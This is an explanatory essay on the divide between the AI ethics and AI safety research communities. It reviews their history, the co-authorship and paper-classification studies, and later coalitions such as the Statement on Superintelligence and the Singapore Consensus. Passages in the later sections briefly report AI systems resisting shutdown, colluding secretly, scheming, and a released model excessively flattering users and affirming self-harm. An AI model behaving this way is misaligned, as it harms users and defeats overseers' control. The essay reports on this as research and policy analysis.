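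Ahmed and colleagues began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruism. His fund collapsed with his company that year, but the community kept growing. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used the fund's grants to buy time off from teaching without asking what project the money served.

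Money helps explain why the safety community grew so quickly and why others resented it. It can't explain the original separation, since the first fairness workshop took place before Musk or Open Philanthropy had paid for any mainstream safety research. The two fields' funding also overlapped at first. Crawford, Whittaker, Gebru and Mitchell all worked for large technology companies, as did many people in AI safety. The difference in funding became sharper when Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell.

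Ahmed and colleagues decided not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show that the safety community is more close-knit than the ethics community, though it probably is. At the workshop, Ahmed suggested that fairness researchers could learn from how safety researchers build a community. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included the study, told Hendrix that his own side lacked the safety community's money, attention and coherence.

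The March letter warned of digital minds that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The reply attributed the danger to companies and the people who run them. People who hold the first view may want the best-informed companies to lead the safety work, but those who hold the second will see that as asking the companies they blame to investigate themselves. Gebru's dismissal made the second view much more persuasive to her colleagues.

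The contrast is only partial, because the March letter also said that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make such decisions, and not everyone in AI ethics put power at the centre. Jenna Burrell, Metcalf's co-editor, recalled that papers on power and AI had trouble finding a publisher, and Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had more or less told their contributors not to name power.

A result from technical safety research can support the critics' view. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a system that pursues only some of the things a person cares about. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system sacrifices whatever it doesn't measure. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell made the same argument about people whose interests a system neglects.

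Suppose a city has 30 repair crews, ten for each of three districts, and lets software assign them based on complaints from only two districts. The software will send 15 crews to each of those and none to the third, whose residents lose the ten crews they had. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof assumes the goals are independent. If people from the other districts drive through the third one every day, repairing its roads could reduce their complaints, so the software might send crews there. Even so, the mathematics that safety researchers use to explain why a superintelligence might be dangerous also explains why it matters who is left out of today's systems.

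In a 2024 article, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that much of the drive to build human-level AI has roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that the people building it use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. "TESCREAL" is Torres's acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future).

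Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Two of DeepMind's founders had been involved in these movements before they started the company, which Google later bought in the hope of making money. Torres added that people in these movements count a failure to create an enhanced, spacefaring successor to humanity as an existential catastrophe, so when they speak of saving humanity, they may mean something most listeners wouldn't recognise.

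The social ties are visible in a photograph from Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute published, which shows all three founders of DeepMind with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Ilya Sutskever. Musk and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI that December. But these ties don't establish what motivates everyone who works on AI safety, and Torres accepts that many employees of AI companies reject these ideas or don't know about them. The history of an idea also can't settle whether AI could escape human control.

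Häggström, who describes himself as mainly on the safety side, concedes part of the argument. He notes that the heads of the leading companies endorse safety while racing ahead, and that talk of slowing AI down was largely taboo among safety researchers until recently. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. They quoted him calling replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but left out his last 14 words, in which he said that bias was happening now and that people needed to confront it urgently. Häggström also thinks the case for safety doesn't depend on longtermism, because if AI might kill everyone alive within years, people have reason to prevent it even if they don't care about the distant future.

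Häggström's own explanation of the critics is less convincing. He suggests that years of jokes about the Terminator have made them think AI safety is silly, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody. He labels this speculation. However, Andrew Ng and AAAI's spokesman also played down superintelligence, and neither did so in those terms. Like Gebru and Torres, Häggström explains his opponents' beliefs by their background, when some of them may simply find the arguments for existential risk weak.

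Bristow and Thorburn think the main difference between the two communities is that one considers uncontrollable AI a serious possibility and the other considers it negligible. That disagreement makes their other disagreements harder to settle. But people who disagreed about the same thing still signed the 2015 letter together.

**Attention from governments.** In 2016 superintelligence had little place in White House policy, so the two communities had little to fight over in Washington. By 2023 both wanted to shape the same laws, and the argument that one community's concerns distract from the other's became common. Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected about as many from each side. His finding fits a dispute over attention, since the safety community had just gained a great deal of it and had less reason to complain.

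### Was there a coalition to break up?

In July 2023, journalists asked Bender about the "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. In an essay that OODA Loop excerpted, she called this description ahistorical because a schism implies that the two sides were once together.

We can check this using records of the Puerto Rico conference. The table shows who started the main AI ethics institutions and whether each founder appears in the conference programme or among the 79 people named under the group photograph.

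| Institution | First year | Founders or first organisers | In the Puerto Rico records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness workshops | 2014 | Hardt, Barocas | Neither |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Crawford, Whittaker | Neither |
| FAccT | 2018 | Sorelle Friedler and Christo Wilson, editors of the first proceedings | Neither |
| AIES | 2018 | Furman, Marchant, Price, Rossi | Price and Rossi |
| DAIR | 2021 | Gebru | No |

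The photograph may not show everyone who attended, and Gebru was still a doctoral student, so her absence is not surprising. Some of these people could have signed the open letter without going to the conference. But it seems fairly clear that the founders of the fairness workshops, AI Now, FAccT and DAIR had not belonged to the group that met in Puerto Rico, so they did not break away from it.

AIES is the exception. Rossi had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and the first AIES brought together computer science, economics, law and philosophy, much as that conference had in 2015. So part of what people now call AI ethics grew out of the 2015 coalition, though not the part that wrote the reply to the March letter. At the Puerto Rico conference, Wendell Wallach and James Moor represented machine ethics, one of the older traditions behind the field.

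A few people changed sides or kept ties to both. Torres spent ten years in the movements that the acronym describes and worked on AI safety before becoming one of its fiercest critics. Calo, Crawford's co-author, never broke with the Future of Life Institute and kept attending its meetings.

The 2015 coalition did split, mainly among the computer scientists who had given it its standing. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, had all signed the 2015 letter. In 2023 Bengio signed the call for a pause, and Hinton signed the statement on extinction. Someone forged LeCun's signature on the call for a pause. In June of that year, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI posed an existential risk. Mitchell is a computer scientist whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists.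 She and LeCun agreed about extinction but little else, as LeCun wanted AI development to go faster.

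## How separate are the two fields now?

The quarrels of 2023 mostly involved well-known people who wrote open letters or took part in public debates. Most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety do neither. Two pairs of researchers have studied how far apart the fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom, and at what those papers say about the other field. Both pairs found a wide gap, which is probably real but smaller than their most striking numbers suggest.

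### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship at twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". A language model then discarded papers whose main topic belonged to neither field, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

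They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total it matched from both lists. A paper that scores 1 is purely safety, one that scores 0 is purely ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". An author's score combines the scores of their papers. The map shows 4,564 people and links any two who have written a paper together. It leaves out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

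Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, is measured here as the share of links that join two authors from the same field. Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1%. Some links would stay within one field by chance, since two people picked at random from two equal groups match half the time. To account for this, they kept every link in place, shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, and recalculated homophily, repeating the process 1,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in 100 gave a figure as high as the real one.

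### What is wrong with the 83%

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be quite right, because homophily among such authors has to be 100%. A purely safety author has written only safety papers and a purely ethics author only ethics papers, so any paper they wrote together would have to be both at once.

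The separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. So Roytburg and Miller seem to have put every mixed author on one side or the other, probably the side they leaned towards. This matters a lot, because 51% of the people on the map are mixed. The share is high partly because someone with more papers has more chances to match a keyword from the other list. Among authors with a single paper, only 9% are mixed. But the high share also fits the argument in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) that a simple division into ethics and safety is not an accurate model of the debate.

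The shuffled-label test has another weakness. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels will tend to match even if nobody cares which field a colleague comes from. Suppose two authors have three papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss decides the topic of every paper. If the joint paper is about safety, each author leans towards safety unless both of their other papers are about ethics, which happens one time in four. The chance that the two authors end up on the same side is

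(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

If two co-authors share two of their three papers, the chance that they get the same label rises to 75%, even if they choose each paper's field by tossing a coin. Shuffling the labels breaks this connection and lowers the figure to about 50%, so the test would show homophily even when the choices were random. The observed figure is above 75%, which suggests some real separation, although colleagues who publish everything together would also raise it.

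The keywords are also rather broad. "Validation" is on the safety list, so a study of racial bias that mentions a validation experiment can count as mixed. The language model seems to have discarded irrelevant papers well, and it agreed closely with two human checkers. But the keywords alone determined how each remaining paper was classified.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, compares this sorting with a narrower one for 4,317 of the same papers. Silva counts a paper as safety only if it is about highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse or loss of control. The two classifications mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety meet Silva's definition. Most of the others are about the reliability of ordinary systems, or about machine learning in general.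 The 83.1% figure therefore comes from comparing ethics researchers with a much larger group than the people who worry about superintelligence.

Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, because they are unreviewed and many later appear at conferences anyway. But safety researchers publish much of their newest work as preprints or blog posts, so the most insular of them may be missing from the map. Including them could well widen the gap.

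### The authors in between

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and they kept this claim in the version published in July 2026. But their results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author.

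Almost all of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people connect everybody else. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so it is weak evidence that a few go-betweens hold the two fields together. They also call the connections fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% of authors falls from 58% to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected people, but it falls to zero with shuffled labels too.

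Path lengths are more informative. The table shows the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

A safety author and an ethics author are less likely to be connected within five steps than they would be if the labels were assigned at random (21.5%). But they are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics authors are. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered among themselves as well as separate from safety researchers.

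Researchers in the two fields also publish at some of the same conferences. In Silva's own collection of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language. The three specialist ethics conferences published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers. Safety has also grown much faster than ethics, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213.

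### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. For safety, they started with the mainly peer-reviewed papers in an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and added work from 35 laboratories and other groups, including preprints, for a total of 1,780 papers.

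Each paper was rated from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes of engagement. The percentages below leave out 19 papers whose full text couldn't be found.

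| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Puts both fields' concerns side by side without discussing the tensions | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
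| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's view of the problem | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged from the other field, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on measuring bias in loan decisions will count as disengaged because AI safety isn't relevant to its topic. The safety collection also includes general papers from companies such as Google and OpenAI, among them one on how a language model can read very long documents. Neither pair of researchers compared the gap between ethics and safety with the gap between two other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, so it's hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

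Confrontation is rare, and 26 of the 32 confronting papers come from ethics. Some argue that fears about loss of control assume AI works much better than it does. The imbalance fits Häggström's finding about which side more often told the other to be quiet, but it may partly reflect the sample. The ethics conferences publish essays and social criticism, whereas most of the safety collection is technical. A safety researcher who wanted to attack AI ethics would probably do it on an online forum, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't include forums.

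### How far to trust the scores

The language model GPT-6 Luna read the papers and gave the scores, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was not very good at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if convinced. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were, so they are weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

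The check was also more likely to catch papers wrongly placed in one of the three rare modes than papers wrongly left out of them. It covered all 172 papers that the model had first placed in those modes, but only 100 of the rest. If 2% of the papers now classed as disengaged were misclassified, about 67 papers would be in the wrong category, more than the total number of bridging papers. A sample of 100 is too small to rule this out. The shares of the rare modes are therefore rough, but the main finding, that most papers don't engage with the other field, would hold even with much larger errors.

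### Where the topics overlap

Papers that never mention the other field may still address the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several topics that both fields study, though they usually approach them differently.

| Topic | In AI ethics | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | Finding out what different groups of people want, and whose values a system should follow | Inferring what people want from their behaviour or their ratings of a system's answers |
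| Interpretability | Explanations for the people a decision affects | The inner workings of a model, so that people can monitor and control it |
| Governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability and misuse |
| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness and effects on people | Whether tests reveal weaknesses and dangerous abilities |

The two fields meet most directly on the subject of values, where they both connect and disagree. About 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confronting papers deal with moral reasoning or people's preferences, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. A bridging paper might take a safety method that trains a model on human preferences and consider whose preferences it should use. A confronting paper might argue that conflicting values can't be combined into a single target.

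Other topics belong almost entirely to one side. Only ethics papers give much space to facial recognition or to how someone can challenge an automated decision, and only safety papers discuss catastrophic risk or AI systems that secretly cooperate with each other.

Research on toxic language shows how easily a problem shared by both fields can end up in only one. Filters that remove toxic text are a safety measure, but several papers in Silva's collection found that such measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers describe the harm as bias, so Silva classifies them under ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its title or abstract. Silva acknowledges that some of this separation results from the paper's definitions, which place most work on social bias under ethics. But the definitions don't explain why only 11% of the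 safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection also lets us see what became of the topics in the 2015 agenda. One of the two researchers labelled each paper with up to three risks, based on its title and abstract.

| Risk | Field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | Ethics | 161 |
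| Mass collection of personal data | Ethics | 74 |
| Job loss and wage inequality | Ethics | 15 |
| Wrongly specified goals and rewards | Safety | 145 |
| AI that improves itself | Safety | 37 |
| AI that resists being shut down | Safety | 34 |

Nobody checked these labels independently, but the differences are large. Bias, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left out, became by far the biggest topic in AI ethics. Jobs, which they listed first, hardly appear, presumably because economists publish in their own journals. So AI ethics isn't just a continuation of the near-term half of the 2015 agenda.

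Long-term concerns don't dominate AI safety research either. In Silva's collection, only 28 safety papers, or 1.3% of a narrowly defined category, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. The true share is probably higher, because researchers often post such work outside the main conferences. At these conferences, though, most safety research is about understanding models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

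### No bridges in robustness research

None of the 59 bridging papers and none of the confronting papers work on making AI systems robust, which includes protecting them against attackers who feed them misleading inputs. About 20% of disengaged papers work on this. At the same rate, roughly 12 of the bridging papers would too.

Ten years after the letter, the papers that discuss both fields are mostly about values and governance rather than technical topics such as security. This is surprising, given that "robust" was half of the 2015 slogan and those technical topics connected the two parts of the priorities document.

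Part of the explanation is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined bridging. They instructed the model not to give a paper a high integration score just for combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique, or for showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination. The paper had to treat these as concerns of the two fields and connect them. Engineers rarely write that way. For example, a method that keeps a medical system accurate for patients unlike those in its training data could be useful to both fields, but its inventors might not mention either.

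The lack of links between the two fields suggests that shared technical problems don't bring research communities together by themselves. For example, both fields study what happens when the world differs from the training data, but safety researchers mostly ask whether the system still works, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. This separation doesn't refute the case that the same research can serve present and future systems.

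There are also conflicts between safeguards that neither field can resolve alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that it is harder for a system to learn both robustly and privately than to do either alone. They recommend studying such conflicts systematically, including who bears the harm when one safeguard weakens another.

The language of the two fields has been growing more similar, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This could be an early sign of convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers now use AI to help them write, which may be making all papers sound alike.

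### What the papers can't show about the 2015 coalition

Showing that a coalition fell apart would require evidence of connections that later disappeared, but neither study covers both fields before 2018. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data include some safety papers from before 2018 but no ethics papers, because FAccT and AIES didn't exist yet. A gap in 2025 could be the result of a split, or the two fields could have been this far apart from the beginning, as the separate origins of the fairness workshops suggest.

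A better test would follow the leaders of the 37 projects funded in 2015 and check whether the near-term and long-term groups began to write papers together or cite each other after the grants, and whether they later stopped. All of the leaders had been publishing for years before 2015, so their work before and after could be compared. No such study seems to exist.

Papers are also poor evidence of what researchers care about. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. One doctoral student, whose adviser only wanted better benchmark scores and human-level AI, planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions that seemed important while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. This would be relabelling to satisfy an adviser rather than a funder, and anyone sorting the student's papers by keyword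 could easily miss it.

In the survey, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, though technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines. One philosophically minded researcher thought the two fields' methods differed but "the mental structure is the same", and had trouble finding the right people to work with. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant for both communities, so their respondents were probably friendlier to the other field than most researchers are.

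The 2015 coalition never depended on co-authorship. A law professor and a computer scientist could sign the letter and support the same research budget without ever writing a paper together. All the figures in both studies are compatible with Arvind Narayanan's impression that the two camps help each other without meaning to.

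## What happened when the two sets of concerns were joined again?

Since 2015, the Future of Life Institute has built several more coalitions of people who worry about AI for different reasons, and researchers and governments have built others. Some share a list of topics, as the signatories of the 2015 letter did. Others share a single demand, and one shares little beyond a conference.

### The Asilomar Principles

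In January 2017, two years after the Puerto Rico meeting, the institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. Its staff had compiled a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the guests. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing competing versions of one principle, and everyone then said which versions they supported. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of the participants supported each of the final 23 principles.

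Five principles are about research, 13 about ethics and values, and five about "longer-term issues". The ethics group includes privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, but none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination. The longer-term group is much more explicit than the 2015 letter. It covers existential risk, self-improving AI, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

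About 5,700 people signed, roughly 1,800 of them AI or robotics researchers. Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun both signed, so mentioning existential risk did not drive away all the prominent researchers the organisers had taken care not to alarm in 2015.

Some signatories were still uneasy. Dan Weld, who had received one of the near-term grants, agreed that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he thought this principle suggested that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, a concern he called a distraction. He was much more worried about job loss and terrorists using AI. Yoshua Bengio connected the two sets of concerns, arguing that people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies, so sharing its benefits widely also makes it safer.

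Weld could sign despite his doubts because the principle committed him to very little. The 90% threshold favoured such principles, since a minority of just over a tenth could keep any principle off the list. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but in a non-binding resolution.

### A joint letter to Congress

In October 2023, seven months after its call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute wrote to eight members of Congress with Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), finally gave discrimination a clear place, listing algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses alongside chemical weapons and loss of control. It urged Congress to reject the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes.

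They also demanded a federal licensing system for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control, and the most capable models would get the strictest scrutiny. Before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to show that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

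This is close to what Stix and Maas had recommended, because people could support the same policy for different reasons. The policy would be hard to carry out, though. An inspector can compare how often a lender's software refuses people from different groups, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether a very capable system will stay under human control.

Only the two organisations signed. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Alondra Nelson and others signed a separate statement warning that power would become more concentrated if governments treated a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on risk. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had also told Congress that industry shouldn't dominate the discussion, so the two sides agreed on this point but made it separately. The same Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law.

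### One demand, many reasons

The Future of Life Institute tried nearly the opposite approach with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The single-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

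Nearer-term concerns, such as economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties, appear only in the 2025 statement's short introduction, which lists them alongside threats to national security and human extinction as reasons for the demand. People could sign in 2025 for almost any reason as long as they shared that one demand, whereas the 2015 signatories shared a vague request that covered many topics.

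The call for a prohibition attracted a wide mix of signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI and five Nobel laureates also signed, as did Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt gave a present-day reason for the long-term ban, complaining that AI companies wanted to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.

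The statement now has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the call for a pause. An earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The number therefore measures public support and can't be compared directly with the 2015 letter's total, because that letter was aimed mainly at researchers.

Even the one-sentence text could be read in different ways. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition". Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to come from the institute's own poll, in which 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, but someone can want regulation and still want superintelligence soon. A more relevant result is that 64% thought nobody should develop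 it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The next coalition went back to a long list of concerns. Its members met in New Orleans in late January 2026 to agree on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March. One of its 33 principles is a prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Others deal with monopolies, privacy, addictive chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

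The organisations that endorsed it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) also signed, along with ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign mainly about superintelligence. Bannon and Rice signed again, as did Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot.

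The length of the list of organisations is not very informative. Several names appear twice, one is a travel website, and one entry is just "Self". Some of the larger members already had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, wrote that some provisions, including those on liability, would need more work before they could become policy. Stix and Maas had warned of this weakness in agreements reached without settling the reasons for them.

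None of the 33 principles names bias or discrimination. AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among the organisations, although Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, signed as an individual. The coalition's politics may be part of the explanation. Krueger's account of how opponents linked AI safety to "wokeness" suggests that a principle on racial bias could have driven away some of the declaration's conservative supporters. But this is a guess, because the institute has not published a record of the drafting.

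### Research programmes and a shared conference

Meanwhile, Tegmark, Russell and Bengio were helping to lead a different coalition that included people from the AI companies. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, officials from government institutes, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

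*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Much of this is familiar from 2015. It even explains verification and validation with the same two questions as Russell and colleagues.

Most of the economic and legal part of the old short-term programme is gone. Tegmark and colleagues exclude research on AI policy and concentrate on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. This leaves out self-driving cars, the standard near-term example in 2015. Effects on labour and privacy remain, but as things for researchers to measure.

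The group met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth part on helping society withstand accidents and misuse that prevention fails to stop. Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, had argued in 2022 that the safety community should engage more with near-term work. A section for policymakers sorts the priorities into seven areas, which include child safety and mental health alongside biological weapons and loss of control, but none is about discrimination.

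Shared methods unify this programme more than they did the 2015 one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 after its tests failed to detect how excessively the model flattered users. The model affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Researchers testing for dangerous capabilities have a similar difficulty, because a model may be capable of worse behaviour than they manage to provoke. Better ways of finding rare behaviour would help with both.

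Casper and Mindermann also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without incentives to use them. But the Singapore group leaves out policy research, so its programme can't establish which incentives would work.

Russell has also helped create a forum for both AI ethics and AI safety. According to the CDAC Network, an affiliate of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he chaired the committee that began setting up the association in May 2024. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* lists Russell, Hinton and Margaret Mitchell among the speakers at the first conference, held in Paris in February 2025. Mitchell had been one of the sharpest critics of the call for a pause, so her presence is a better sign that the two fields are coming together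 than another joint declaration by people who already agreed.

Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference in 2026. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items, including a paper on privacy in chatbots and another on which tasks people want robots to take over. This is still few compared with the more than 1,200 papers that Silva counted in each field for 2025. The new association also depends partly on a familiar funder, the Future of Life Institute, whose *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a $1.95 million grant for general support.

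### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

The British government instead separated the two sets of concerns. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He kept the main long-term concern, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

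Kyle told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the institute's staff had always had these priorities, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the same in Fortune (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the government's promise at the launch in November 2023 that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control.

Critics disliked the change for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed the possibility that the government institute would investigate security weaknesses in military AI, but warned that superficial checks could lead to systems being approved before they were ready.

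The government continued some work on bias. Kyle pointed to other programmes in his department, including one that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Whether research on present harms lost anything depends on how much money and expertise those programmes have, which he did not specify. Even so, the government's choice was the opposite of the one the White House made in 2016.

The table compares how each attempt treats three of the main concerns.

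| Attempt | Discrimination | Jobs and prosperity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Absent | A principle on shared prosperity | Covered by several principles |
| Letter to Congress, 2023 | Part of the licensing test | Listed as a present harm | Part of the licensing test |
| British institute, since 2025 | Left to other programmes | Not part of the announced focus | Kept |
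| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Absent | A reason for the ban | A reason for the ban |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Absent | In the preamble and a principle on shared prosperity | Covered by several principles |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Not one of the seven policy areas | An effect to measure | A research priority |

The letter to Congress, which gave discrimination the most prominent place, had only two signatories. Child protection has done much better and is included in the Singapore Consensus, the declaration and the British institute's new remit.

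### Which messages move the public?

One reason to lead a campaign with children and jobs is that people seem more willing to act on concerns about them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. They wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

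Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions that showed four messages chosen at random, picking the most and least compelling each time. Each message appeared about three times per person and 3,500 times in all. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

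Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

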